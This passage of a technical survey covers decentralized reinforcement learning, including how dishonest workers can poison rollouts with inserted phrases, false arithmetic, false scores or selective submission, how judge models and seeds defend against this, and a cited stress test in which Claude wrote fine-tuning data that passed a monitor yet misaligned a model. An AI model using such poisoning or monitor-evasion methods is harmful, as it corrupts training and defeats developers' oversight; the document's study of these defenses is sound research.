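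For the probability check, each honest machine runs the text it receives through its own copy of the model. It rejects the rollout if any token is not among the 50 most probable at that point, because honest workers in this test chose only from those 50. The check missed the false arithmetic because "5" was probable enough after "2 + 2 =", and it missed the long answers because the current model had written them.

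The judge was a general-purpose model with 14 billion weights, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It read each rollout, wrote a short criticism, and accepted or rejected it. A rejected rollout got a reward of zero even if its answer was correct. Blagoev and colleagues then measured how often different judges accepted poisoned rollouts and honest solutions:

| Judge | Accepted false arithmetic | Accepted inserted phrase | Accepted honest solutions |
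|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 14 billion weights | 1.5% | 3.75% | 74.75% |
| 14 billion weights, without written criticism | 19.4% | 86% | 95% |
| 32 billion weights | 1.2% | 37% | 96% |

The judge that was best at detecting the inserted phrase also rejected about a quarter of the honest solutions, which came from the dataset itself. The largest judge rejected far fewer of them but often missed the phrase, perhaps because it focused on the mathematics.

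Rejecting honest answers directly harms learning. Suppose two of eight answers are correct and the judge rejects one of them. The rejected answer's advantage falls from +1.73 to −0.38, so the trainer discourages a correct solution, while the other correct answer's advantage rises to +2.65. A judge also takes a lot of compute because it writes its criticism one token at a time. The judge in these tests had over nine times as many weights as the models it protected, though a trainer could use a judge of the same size for a much larger policy.

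Blagoev and colleagues also let the model being trained act as its own judge, but it soon accepted everything. It earned rewards for correct answers but none for catching malicious ones. A penalty for drifting from the original model gave little protection and slowed normal learning.

None of the attackers tried to get around a defense. A judge may be especially easy to mislead because it reads text the attacker wrote.

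Shared random seeds, as in Token-DiFR, offer stronger protection because the validator doesn't have to recognize harmful content. An inserted phrase, a false "5", or a long answer that the worker picked from many attempts wouldn't match the tokens the seed produces. The validator would have to check the largest mismatches as well as the average, since one altered digit hardly changes an average over thousands of tokens. Blagoev and colleagues suggested a strict version, with a public seed and exactly reproducible computation, but did not test it.

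### Altered text on a paid network

Workers on a live network have also altered text, apparently for money. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes an early version of grail, which trained a 1.5-billion-weight model and paid workers according to how many valid rollouts they produced. Some workers edited the opening of a rollout so that it gave away the answer. The model then had little left to work out, so the rollouts became much shorter and took much less compute to produce.

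The hidden-state proofs did not detect this, so the validators began to check the probabilities of the first tokens separately from those of the whole text. This check sometimes flags honest work, so a worker is banned only if a significant fraction of its sampled rollouts look suspicious. A ban lasts about two hours.

Validators check rollouts in the six-minute window after workers generate them, while the trainer is already using them. The trainer made about 320 updates in 100 windows, so a new cheat could influence roughly three updates before a validator caught it. Templar Research reports that this did not destabilize learning. Three updates would probably teach the policy very little, since even the phrase attack needed about 40 iterations at a high learning rate. But a saboteur who kept returning could have more effect.

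### Harmless-looking data can still misalign a model

Recent work on fine-tuning gives another reason not to rely on a judge. Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples, which developers often screen for harmful content. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stress test at Anthropic in which a Claude model was told to write fine-tuning data that would pass a monitor and still make a small research model misaligned. Claude could practice against the monitor and succeeded after enough attempts.

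Examples that are harmless alone can also become harmful in combination. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by another model instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, and all the prompts included the name Michael. The fine-tuned model never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 ordinary lists whose prompts did not mention Michael, the model answered in German on 72% of test prompts that included the name. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the ordinary lists taught the model to connect German with the name instead of with number lists in general.

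A judge that reads one rollout at a time could not detect such an interaction. An open network also mixes honest rollouts with any dishonest ones, which seems similar to the mixture in this experiment. But both studies tested only fine-tuning data. In reinforcement learning, the trainer discourages low-scoring text instead of imitating everything, so it is unknown how much of the risk carries over.

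### Reporting a false score

False scores can make genuine text harmful to training. With eight answers again, two of them correct, the correct answers have an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. If the worker marks one wrong answer as correct, that answer's advantage rises to +1.29, the same as the two correct ones. If the worker reverses every score, the six wrong answers get +0.58 and the two correct ones get −1.73. The policy wrote all eight answers, so even a perfect check that the text came from the policy would not detect the false scores.

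A worker's incentive to lie about scores depends on how the trainer pays. On grail, pay depends on the number of valid rollouts, whether or not they are correct, so a worker's owner who only wants money has no reason to inflate the scores. Paying for correct answers would create that reason. But marking every answer as correct would do little harm to the model, because equal scores give every rollout an advantage of zero.

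Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of wrong scores, most of which came from faulty scoring programs instead of dishonest workers. They found that random errors mostly slow learning. In a simple model, the strength of the training signal is multiplied by:

1 − share of wrong answers marked correct − share of correct answers marked wrong

This holds exactly if the trainer does not divide by the standard deviation. If a quarter of all scores are reversed at random, both shares are 0.25 and half of the signal remains. If half of the scores are reversed, no signal remains, and if more than half are reversed, the policy learns to give wrong answers.

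Some models withstand a lot of this noise. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters collapsed when 30% were reversed.

Errors that consistently reward the same habit are more dangerous because the policy can learn to trigger them. In another experiment, a scoring program accepted any answer that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A saboteur could also consistently report false scores, but only for its own rollouts. Honest workers would still mark the habit as wrong in theirs, so a small share of false scores should have a weaker effect than a faulty program that scores every rollout.

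### Who should compute the score

The simplest defense is for the trainer to ignore the workers' scores and compute its own. This is easy for mathematics because the trainer already receives the text and only has to compare the final answer with the reference. In INTELLECT-2, 91% of the tasks were mathematics problems, but the workers still computed the scores, and the validators checked that the reported values fell within set limits. This check catches an impossible reward of 50 but not a wrong answer marked 1. On grail, validators recompute the rewards for a sample of rollouts and compare them with the reported values.

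Workers and validators also have to use the same scoring program with the same settings. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which two configurations of one program gave different results for 49.9% of answers that were mathematically identical to the reference but written differently. A validator with slightly different settings could therefore punish honest workers.

Programming tasks are harder to score centrally because scoring them requires running code that the model wrote and that a dishonest worker might have altered. INTELLECT-2's workers ran this code in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the machine. Jaghouar and colleagues considered this sufficient for simple programming challenges but expected to need stronger isolation for tasks that require access to files. If the trainer scores the code, it has to provide the isolation and the extra computing power.

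Agents' rollouts also include results from tools, and if the tools run on the worker's machine, the worker could invent a test or search result. Checking token probabilities wouldn't expose this because the policy doesn't write the tool's output. The trainer can run the tools itself, as Cursor did by keeping its coding environments on machines it controlled, or have validators repeat some of the tool calls.

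If the trainer computes the scores, it can also keep the reference answers secret. Workers then can't copy them, and a saboteur can't be sure which rollouts will earn a high reward. This offers limited protection, because a worker can have the model solve a problem several times and assume that the most common answer is correct. These guesses improve as training makes the policy better. Blagoev and colleagues repeated the phrase and long-answer attacks with the reference answers hidden, and both worked about as well as before.

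Keeping the answers secret from workers should help more with hard problems. If the policy solves a problem once in 50 attempts, its most common answer is probably wrong, so a worker can't rely on it to guess the correct one. But many training sets are public, including INTELLECT-2's, so workers may be able to find the answers even if they aren't stored on their machines.

### Sending only some of the attempts

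A worker can also mislead the trainer by submitting only some of its rollouts, even if every one it submits is genuine and correctly scored. Suppose the policy solves a problem in one attempt out of four. A group of eight unfiltered rollouts would then contain two correct answers on average. A worker whose pay depends on correct answers might discard failures and try again until half or all of the group is correct.

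| Correct answers among the eight sent | Attempts needed on average | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (honest) | 8 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 16 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 8 | 32 | 0 | None sent |

With four correct answers, the problem appears easier than it is, and the trainer gives each success less credit. The damage is limited if the worker discards failures at random, because the trainer still compares typical successes with typical failures. The total advantage of the correct answers rises slightly, from 3.46 to 4. But a trainer that drops problems once the policy usually solves them might drop this one too early. If the worker sends only successes, the group has no training signal, and 32 attempts are wasted.

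Choosing rollouts by something other than their score can do more harm. In the long-answer attack, the attacker had the current model write many answers and sent the longest correct ones. A worker paid per rollout has the opposite motive, because abandoning attempts that run long would save money. The trainer would then rarely receive successful examples of long reasoning and could not reinforce it.

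INTELLECT-2 assigned prompts to workers, which prevented only some selective submission. The seed that determined each worker's prompts depended on the machine's address, the training step and the number of files the machine had already submitted for that step. That number rose only after a submission, so a worker couldn't skip to easier problems just by discarding a file. But the worker could still choose which answers to submit. It could write 30 answers to a prompt and submit 16, and all 16 would pass TOPLOC.

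Assigning a token-sampling seed to each of the 16 rollouts would close most of this gap, because a worker couldn't replace a failure with a later success. The worker could still withhold the failure and claim that its machine crashed. The trainer should therefore wait for complete groups. If a rollout is missing, the trainer should give its prompt to another worker, as AuroraRL does when a lease expires, but with the same seed. That worker would usually write nearly the same text, so withholding a rollout would delay training without changing what the policy learns.

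An owner who registers several machines gets several sets of prompts and could leave the least convenient ones unanswered. Grail discourages owners from splitting their work among several identities by making pay proportional to the fourth power of each worker's share of the rollouts. Two identities that each produce half the output together earn 2 × (1/2)⁴, or one-eighth, of what a single identity would.

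This rule also favors very large workers. The top worker on grail produced over 7,000 rollouts per window, about as many as 55 A100s running the standard software. A dishonest owner of a worker that large could supply enough of the rollouts to make poisoning much easier.

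## Sharing rollouts among models that are trained separately

Volunteers who generate rollouts for INTELLECT-2 or grail help train someone else's model. They could instead each train their own model and exchange scored text, so that one participant's solution becomes training data for the others. Nobody would then have to download new weights every few minutes or merge a stranger's update. This is difficult because each model has to learn from text that a different model wrote. Early results looked very good, but in later tests, simply pooling the text worked worse than training each model alone.

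### Many models instead of one

| Arrangement | What the machines exchange | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Training one model together, as in INTELLECT-2 | Rollouts one way, new weights the other | One model |
| Averaging weights, as in DiLoCo | Weights, or changes to them | One model |
| Distillation | A teacher's text or token probabilities | A better student and an unchanged teacher |
| Sharing rollouts | Scored text, in all directions | One model per participant |

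Averaging combines each weight with its counterpart in the other copies, so all the models need the same architecture. Models that share rollouts as text can have different architectures, because each one can convert the text into its own tokens. Distillation can also use text, but the student imitates whatever the teacher provides, and the teacher doesn't learn from the student. A model that shares rollouts learns from the scores which answers to imitate and which to avoid, and its own answers help train the others.

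The traffic is tiny. Eight answers of 500 tokens take up about 16 KB, compared with 62 GB for one copy of INTELLECT-2's weights.

Memory is a bigger obstacle than in INTELLECT-2, because every participant has to train a model. Training takes 18 bytes per weight, so a 24 GB gaming card can train a model of at most 1.3 billion weights, though it can generate rollouts for a 32-billion-weight model rounded to four bits. Training only an adapter would raise the limit on training.

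### One round of SAPO

Amico, Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *Sharing is Caring*, introduced a method of this kind called SAPO (Swarm Sampling Policy Optimization). They work at Gensyn, a company that is building a network for decentralized machine learning. Each participating machine, or node, holds a model, a set of questions with known answers, and a program that checks answers. The nodes don't need to have the same model, hardware or questions. In each round, a node does the following:

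1. It picks a batch of questions and writes several answers to each.
2. It broadcasts some of the questions, along with its answers, the reference answer and instructions for checking.
3. It selects training data from its own batch and from what other nodes have broadcast, using whatever filter its owner prefers.
4. It scores the selected answers with its own program.
5. It updates its weights with GRPO or a similar method.

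A node that uses no rollouts from its peers is doing ordinary reinforcement learning. A node can also contribute answers without training a model, so in principle even a person could take part.

Rescoring answers protects a node from peers who lie about their scores, but peers also supply the reference answers. If a reference answer is wrong, the node's scoring program will reward wrong answers unless the node can work out the correct one. Rescoring also gave no protection against the attackers in Blagoev and colleagues' experiments, who put unwanted text into correct answers.

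### Treating a peer's text as one's own

A trainer that uses stale rollouts can correct for the older policy with a probability ratio. Suppose a peer gave a word a probability of 0.5 and the learner gives it 0.01. The ratio is 0.02, so the word should hardly count. SAPO's nodes send only text, without probabilities. The learner computes its own probability for the word and proceeds as if it had generated the word itself. The ratio then starts at 1, and the word counts 50 times as much as it would with the correction.

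The update is therefore closer to imitating the peers' good answers and avoiding their bad ones, and it no longer estimates how to raise the learner's own average reward. This can help when the learner fails every attempt at a hard problem, because it can still learn from a peer's correct answer. But some updates go toward avoiding mistakes the learner would never have made.

Different models can assign very different probabilities to the same text, far more different than a few steps of staleness would make them. In *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities that a 1.7-billion-weight model and a 4-billion-weight model from the same family gave to answers written by the larger one. On average, the smaller model gave each token about 0.9 times the probability that the larger one did. Over a 700-token answer, this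 makes the whole text more than 10³⁰ times less likely under the smaller model.

### Eight copies of a small model

Amico and colleagues tested SAPO on eight copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has half a billion weights. The questions came from Reasoning Gym, a program that generates new problems and checks the answers, and covered nine kinds of problem, including arithmetic, logic, calendar puzzles and patterns in grids. In each of 2,000 training rounds, every node trained on eight questions with eight answers each, but the number of questions that came from peers varied. Nodes discarded any question from a peer whose answers all had the same score, and chose at random from the rest.

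| Own questions / peers' questions | Groups on offer from peers | Total reward | Useful groups per node, if one in four is useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 0 | – | 562 | 2 |
| 6 / 2 | 42 | 854 | 3.5 |
| 4 / 4 | 28 | 1,093 | 5 |
| 2 / 6 | 14 | 946 | 4 |

With an even mix of their own and shared rollouts, the nodes' total reward was 94% higher than without sharing, though each node generated only half as many answers. The total covers the whole run, so part of the gain could come from learning sooner rather than ending up better, but peak rewards were also higher.

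Taking six of the eight questions from peers gave worse results than taking four. The rewards swung widely as the models learned and then forgot. Amico and colleagues suggest that the better nodes were learning from the answers of worse ones, and that the shared pool was poor because each node contributed little to it.

The comparison was unfair to the nodes that trained alone, because they had to use all of their own groups, even uninformative ones. Nodes that shared rollouts could fill up to six of their eight places with groups that were certain to be useful.

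The last column of the table roughly estimates how much this could matter. Suppose one group in four is useful, meaning it has both right and wrong answers. A node working alone then gets two useful groups per round. With an even mix, it gets one from its own four questions and four from its peers. When it takes six groups from its peers, only about 3.5 of the 14 on offer are useful. Ranking the setups by useful groups gives the same order as ranking them by measured reward, for any useful share between a fifth and a third. Amico and colleagues don't report the actual share, but filtering alone could plausibly explain both the gain and the drop at the end.

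A model training alone can also filter its answers. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, drops answers with zero advantage, as *Contextual Rollout Bandits for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes. *Improving Sampling Efficiency in RLVR through Adaptive Rollout and Response Reuse* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that generates answers in stages and stops once one is correct. On mathematics problems, this method matched DAPO with up to 4.2 times fewer answers. SAPO needs to be compared with a model that trains alone and does something similar.

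The paper's reported learning rate of 0.001 is another concern. It is the default for Adam and 200 times the highest rate that Miahi and Belilovsky found stable. If the team really used that rate, it may have caused some of the swings, and the best mix could be different at a normal rate.

### The open demonstration

Gensyn also ran SAPO on an open network, where thousands of its community members contributed nodes with various models and hardware. After each round, a node could request a test question from a judge run by Gensyn. The judge picked one from the same kinds of problem, and the node had one attempt at it. Because nodes came and went, the team counted only the rounds each node took part in.

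Qwen2.5-0.5B did better in the swarm than alone, and the difference became statistically significant after about 175 rounds. Qwen3-0.6B did about equally well either way. Amico and colleagues conclude that sharing helps "mid-capacity" models most, but these two are nearly the same size. Perhaps Qwen3 had less to learn from the other models because it was the stronger of the two.

The nodes in this demonstration chose peers' rollouts at random without filtering, so filtering can't explain Qwen2.5's gain. The gain is the best evidence in the paper that sharing itself helps. Some of it may only be formatting, because a model that learns the format expected by the checking program from its peers scores higher without reasoning any better. In early experiments, the team rewarded answers for using this format, but dropped the reward because the format spread through the swarm almost immediately.

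### Can a strong model learn from a weak one?

Zhang, Huang and colleagues trained pairs of different models on the same 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared plain pooling of rollouts with their own method, HACPO, and with training alone by GSPO, a variant of GRPO that computes one ratio for each whole answer. The table gives average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Partner | Before training | Alone | Alone, twice the rollouts | Plain pooling | HACPO |
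|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.5% | 68.4% | 69.1% | 58.3% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B | 78.9% | 79.9% | 79.9% | 69.1% | 81.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.8% | 46.7% | 46.5% | 42.5% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 41.2% | 57.8% | 57.5% | 52.6% | 60.1% |

Plain pooling was worse than training alone for every model, and it left the first two worse than they had been before training.

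HACPO corrects for the differences between partners. It adjusts the baseline for each model's average success rate, so a weak model's answers aren't judged by a strong model's average. It gives more weight to a stronger partner's answers and less to a weaker one's, and it reduces the weight of text that the learner would have been unlikely to write. With these corrections, the stronger model in each pair scored about two points higher than when it trained alone.

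A weaker model can contribute because it does better than its partner on some problems. The 1.7-billion-weight model had a higher success rate than the 4-billion-weight one on 8.4% of the problems. With only eight attempts per problem, some of these cases must be luck, but the smaller model also solved some problems that the larger one failed every time.

The paper reports an average gain of 3.6 percentage points over training alone with twice the rollouts. One of the averages behind this figure doesn't match the scores in its row, and correcting it gives about 3.3. The result seems fairly solid for the last pair in the table. On MATH-500, a set of 500 problems, both models gained just under three points on average over five runs. In a trio of models from three different families, each gained less than two points over training alone with three times the rollouts.

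The benchmarks were separate from the training problems, so these results are better evidence than SAPO's rewards. But the benchmarks all tested mathematics, so it is unclear whether the gains carry over to other subjects. The largest model had 8 billion weights, and its partner had 4 billion. A much stronger model might not benefit from the answers of small models on laptops.

Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026) also found in *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models* that pooling lowered average accuracy. They paired a mathematics model with 1.5 billion weights and a general model with 1.7 billion. Pooling helped the stronger model for part of the run but held back the weaker one. They also constructed a simple theoretical case in which pooling pushes the learner in the opposite direction from the one its own rollouts would.

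Two narrower kinds of sharing worked better. In one, the models exchanged only scores, which changed the baseline but not the text each model learned from. This did slightly better than training alone for most of the run. In the other, a model imitated a peer's correct answer only when all of its own attempts at that problem had failed. This worked best and added less than 1% overhead to rollout generation. It keeps the main benefit of sharing, help with problems the model can't yet solve, without changing the rest of the training.

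These successors are less suited to loosely coordinated networks than SAPO. Both teams had their models answer the same questions at the same step. HACPO also needs the probability that the partner model gave to each answer, which an untrusted partner could misreport. Zhang, Huang and colleagues ran their experiments on eight data-center GPUs, so nobody seems to have shown yet that the corrected methods work across widely distributed machines.

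### Distillation from a stronger model

Zhang, Huang and colleagues also compared HACPO with distillation, in which the 1.7-billion-weight model wrote answers and learned from the probabilities a 4-billion-weight teacher assigned to them. The smaller model reached 40.6%, compared with 46.7% when it trained alone. But the teacher was the untrained base model, which scored only 41.2%, so there was little to learn by imitating it.

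When the teacher was first trained with reinforcement learning and scored 57.5%, the student reached 46.0%, still no better than when it trained alone. Training the teacher and then the student took 6 hours and 26 minutes, while training both together with HACPO took 5 hours and 31 minutes. Sharing rollouts therefore worked better than distillation when the better model was only moderately better and also needed training.

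A much stronger teacher would probably change the result. Qwen3-4B is Qwen3-4B-Base after distillation from stronger models, and it scored 63.5% before any of this training. The base model reached only 60.1% with HACPO. The comparison doesn't control for compute, and Qwen's developers may have spent far more on the distillation. But anyone can download Qwen3-4B, so a volunteer who wants a good small model gains more by starting from it than by training the base model with peers. Rollout sharing makes more sense when no stronger model is available to learn from.

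### What became of RL Swarm

Gensyn's demonstration ran on RL Swarm, its software for peer-to-peer reinforcement learning. Gensyn's *RL Swarm* announcement describes the original version, in which models also criticized each other's answers. In November 2025, Gensyn replaced the Reasoning Gym problems with a coding environment called CodeZero. Volunteers ran models called "solvers", which attempted programming problems, trained locally and shared their rollouts. The standard solver again had half a billion weights.

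According to Gensyn's *CodeZero*, a second model estimated whether the solvers' code would pass its tests, and the system never ran the code. This avoids the danger of running strangers' programs, but it gives up the verifiable reward and makes reward hacking more likely. The announcement includes no measurements of whether the solvers improved.

By early May 2026, Gensyn's *RL Swarm* page on GitHub stated that official swarms were no longer running, and its *RL Swarm (Paused)* page still said so in late November. Neither page gives a reason, but both direct visitors to Delphi, a prediction market that Gensyn (2026) launched in April. The code is public, so volunteers can still run their own swarms.

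The thousands of nodes are weak evidence that people wanted the models they were training, because RL Swarm awarded points for taking part. Participants in the test network also received a bonus when Gensyn sold a cryptocurrency token in December 2025 (Gensyn, 2025).

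## Telling rollout generation apart from ordinary inference serving

Whether volunteers generate rollouts for one central trainer or for each other, their machines do the same work as the servers behind a chatbot. The difference is that a trainer uses the rollouts to update the model, and the workers then generate more with the updated model. An observer can identify a rollout worker fairly reliably by following this loop, but probably not by looking only at the computation on one machine.

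The software doesn't help to tell the two apart either. *WeightBridge* (2026), which describes a tool for transferring weights, gives vLLM and SGLang as examples of rollout software, and both are ordinary serving programs. Poolside uses its Atlas software for customers' requests, internal use, evaluations and rollouts, according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that a company serving customers cares only about speed, while a reinforcement learning developer also needs to know that a faster method hasn't changed the policy's probabilities. This difference affects how engineers set up the software, but an observer would rarely notice it.

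### Why rules on training depend on the difference

Some proposed rules restrict training but allow inference. One example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. The treaty would ban the largest training runs. It also has a separate limit for post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning, as Ruiloba Portilla (2026) explains in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. Much of the work in a reinforcement learning run could escape that limit if inspectors counted rollout generation as inference, but counting all large-scale inference as training would restrict companies that only serve models to customers.

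The UN's *verification of frontier ai* (2025), a brief on checking compliance with AI rules, lists the split of computing between training and inference among the things inspectors could verify now or soon. But even an accurate figure could mislead, because an operator with a workload like Moonshot AI's for Kimi K2 could report spending nearly nine-tenths of its time on inference when all of that inference served training.

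### Six possible signs

An ordinary server loads a model and then only reads its weights. *Towards Memory Specialization* (2025) describes weights as typically immutable during inference, whereas training keeps rewriting them. A rollout worker also only reads the weights while it generates, but it replaces them often, about every 22 minutes in INTELLECT-2, every 10 on Pluralis's Macs and every 6 on grail. It receives a long series of versions of one model, each slightly different from the last, which few ordinary services need. A weight change alone may be innocent, since a provider may be switching between customers' models or reloading a model after a crash.

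New hardware could make frequent weight changes a less useful sign of rollout generation. *Mutable Inference* (2026) proposes a chip that keeps training a model while the model answers requests. The chip writes each new version of the weights to a separate part of its memory, so answers already in progress can finish with the version they started with. If such chips became common, frequent weight changes would be normal in ordinary inference serving too.

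GRPO needs several answers to the same prompt, so repeated prompts are another sign of rollout generation. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a run that generated eight answers per prompt and used a program called Dafny to check the model's code. But ordinary services also generate several answers and pick the best or most common one, and some reinforcement learning methods need only one answer per prompt.

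Rollout workers can also use larger batches than chatbot servers. A chatbot's user is waiting for the first word, so the provider has to limit how many requests each machine handles at once. Training needs many rollouts per minute, but any particular one can take ten minutes. A company that has a model summarize a million documents overnight can use large batches for the same reason.

Where a model's answers are sent is only a weak sign of whether it is generating rollouts. A public chatbot sends answers to thousands of users, while rollout workers send them all to one trainer or storage site. But a company that builds an app on someone else's model also receives every answer at its own server before passing it on to its users.

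Rollouts need scores, so a program usually grades them soon after the worker generates them. *AXLE* (2026) describes a cloud service that checks mathematical proofs. Reinforcement learning sends it a burst of requests at the end of each round of rollouts, typically with thousands of candidate proofs per step. The run with Dafny made about 200,000 checks in total. But AXLE also checks proofs for AI agents that are solving problems and for people who are building datasets, and a coding assistant may run tests on every answer. Scores alone therefore don't show that a model is being trained on the answers. The worker may also have no scores if the trainer computes them.

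Traffic to and from a trainer is a more specific sign of rollout generation. Downloading INTELLECT-2's 62 GB of weights every 22 minutes requires an average of about 47 MB per second. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) measured about 10 kB per second between two servers running a model together. Loading the model caused one large spike at the start, so repeated spikes of that size would look unusual. Sparse updates and adapters make the transfers much smaller, which weakens this sign. An observer would also need to know what the machine at the other end does, because a large download could be a backup, a dataset or another customer's model.

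### What different observers could see

The signs are useful only to someone who can see them. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort methods of checking compliance partly by how much access they require. For rollout generation, the main observers would be someone outside the site, a cloud provider and an on-site inspector.

| Sign | Outside observer | Cloud provider that rents out machines | Inspector with access to code and logs |
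|---|---|---|---|
| Weights keep changing | No | Only as large incoming transfers | Yes |
| Many answers per prompt | No | Not if the customer encrypts its data | Yes |
| Large batches | At most as high power use | Partly, from the chips' activity | Yes |
| One destination | Only with access to network data | Yes | Yes |
| Scores | No | At most as traffic to a scoring service | Yes, if the scoring happens on site |
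| Traffic with a trainer | Only with access to network data | Amounts and addresses, but not the purpose | Yes, but may need to inspect the trainer too |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that satellite and infrared images, news reports and suppliers' records could help reveal hidden data centers. None of these would show what the chips inside were doing, and they would not help find a Mac in someone's home. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) adds that even after a regulator finds a small site, the regulator may struggle to prove that it is part of a training run.

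Open networks are an exception because anyone can join them. An investigator who registered a GPU with a run like INTELLECT-2 would receive the prompts and each new version of the weights, so it would be obvious that the work was rollout generation. This would not reveal who owned the other machines, since INTELLECT-2's relays hid the workers' addresses from each other.

Cloud providers could monitor how much data a customer's machines exchange and with which addresses. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) argues that this might reveal a training run split among several providers, but that detection will be difficult unless the providers share information. A company that also runs the model for its customer knows far more. For example, Fireworks AI handled the weights, prompts and answers for Composer 2, and knew what they were for.

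An inspector with full access could read the code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that this needs little new technology but raises serious privacy and security concerns. It suggests a compromise in which the inspector reads the code once while measuring the chips' power use and network traffic. Afterward, the inspector monitors only these measurements and asks to see the code again if they change. This might reveal a machine that switched from serving customers to training, but would be less likely to reveal one that switched to producing rollouts in similar batches.

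### Workload classifiers find the trainer

Four recent studies distinguished training from inference in their main tests without reading any code. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, recorded nine built-in Nvidia GPU measurements, such as power, temperature and memory use, in about 1,400 runs on nine types of GPU. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a power meter for a whole data center. Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured the traffic between two servers.

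| Study | Main result | What gave training away |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy | The extra computation and energy needed to calculate weight changes |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | Mainly the moment when the chip updates the weights |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Detected at least 96% of training runs, with 1% false alarms | A regular cycle, about a second long, of computing and exchanging gradients |
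| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | About 1 GB per second in training and 10 kB in inference | The exchange of gradients |

A rollout worker does none of the things in the last column, so these methods would probably label it as inference, which accurately describes its computation. Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp list reinforcement learning rollouts among their workloads, so their accuracy figures don't measure how well rollouts can be separated from serving. Rahman and Tajdari also acknowledge that they did not test serving many users at once, which is the most common kind of inference.

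Some rollout workers might still set off an alarm. Kimpson and colleagues warn that large batches of inference, such as a bulk evaluation, can produce a regular cycle like that of training. But an inspector would learn little from such an alarm, because either a benchmark run or a batch of rollouts could cause it.

False alarms also matter when a regulator monitors many machines. In Rahman and Tajdari's main test, about 3.1% of the non-training samples were wrongly flagged as training. At that rate, a single check of 1,000 machines that weren't training would flag about 31. Detection was also less reliable in some tests where the researchers disguised the training.

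The classifiers should be more useful for finding the trainer, because it does everything they detect. They should also catch systems that alternate between generation and training on the same chips. Once inspectors have found a trainer, they can ask where its rollouts come from. Finding trainers may become harder if training and inference grow more alike. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for rules.

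### Hard cases

The signs often appear together in innocent workloads too, so finding four or five of them is weaker evidence than it seems.

| Workload | Weights keep changing | Many answers per prompt | Large batches | One destination | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning rollouts | Yes | Usually | Usually | Yes | Yes |
| Synthetic data generation | No | Often | Yes | Yes | Often |
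| Benchmark of a finished model | No | Often | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Benchmark of each new version during training | Yes | Often | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Batch service | Not usually | Sometimes | Yes | One per customer | Rarely |
| Product whose sessions later become training data | Rarely | Rarely | No | Depends on the product | Sometimes, as user feedback |

To generate synthetic data, a developer might have a fixed model write many solutions, keep the correct ones and train another model on them. The generation looks like a benchmark run, although its purpose is training. If the developer keeps repeating the process with each newly trained model, the result is close to reinforcement learning, though it would be hard to say how many repetitions that takes. Ruiloba Portilla examined public data on models' sizes, costs and scores for signs that laboratories improve models in this way. Ruiloba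 Portilla found that the conditions for it exist, since the cost of running one set of benchmarks fell about 73-fold per year, but could not tell from the data whether laboratories are doing it.

Benchmarks of a model still in training are even harder to distinguish from rollout generation. In the run with Dafny, the researchers tested the policy on a separate set of problems every five steps. The model attempted these problems with its latest weights, and the same program scored the answers. Someone watching the workers would have seen nearly the same activity during tests and rollout generation, but the trainer learned only from the rollouts. The test scores could still affect the final model, because a developer may use them to decide which version to keep.

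A customer might send a batch service 10,000 mathematics problems and ask for 16 answers to each by the next morning. The provider can't tell whether the customer will publish a benchmark, look for the best answers or train a model on them. But if the customer uploads a slightly different version of its own model before each batch, reinforcement learning is by far the most likely explanation.

An answer's purpose can also change after a machine has written it. Suppose a programmer accepts a coding assistant's suggestion, which nobody had planned to use for training. Six months later, the company decides to train on old sessions and counts each accepted suggestion as a success. If the company instead updated its model daily from users' reactions, each answer would both serve a customer and be a rollout, and no measurement could assign it to only one of the two.

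### The computation or its later use

A single rollout differs from an ordinary answer only in how it is later used. The same machine could generate the same text with the same weights, whether to train a model or to answer a customer. Similarly, Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effect of inference as a whole on AI governance depends on whether companies use it to serve customers or as part of training.

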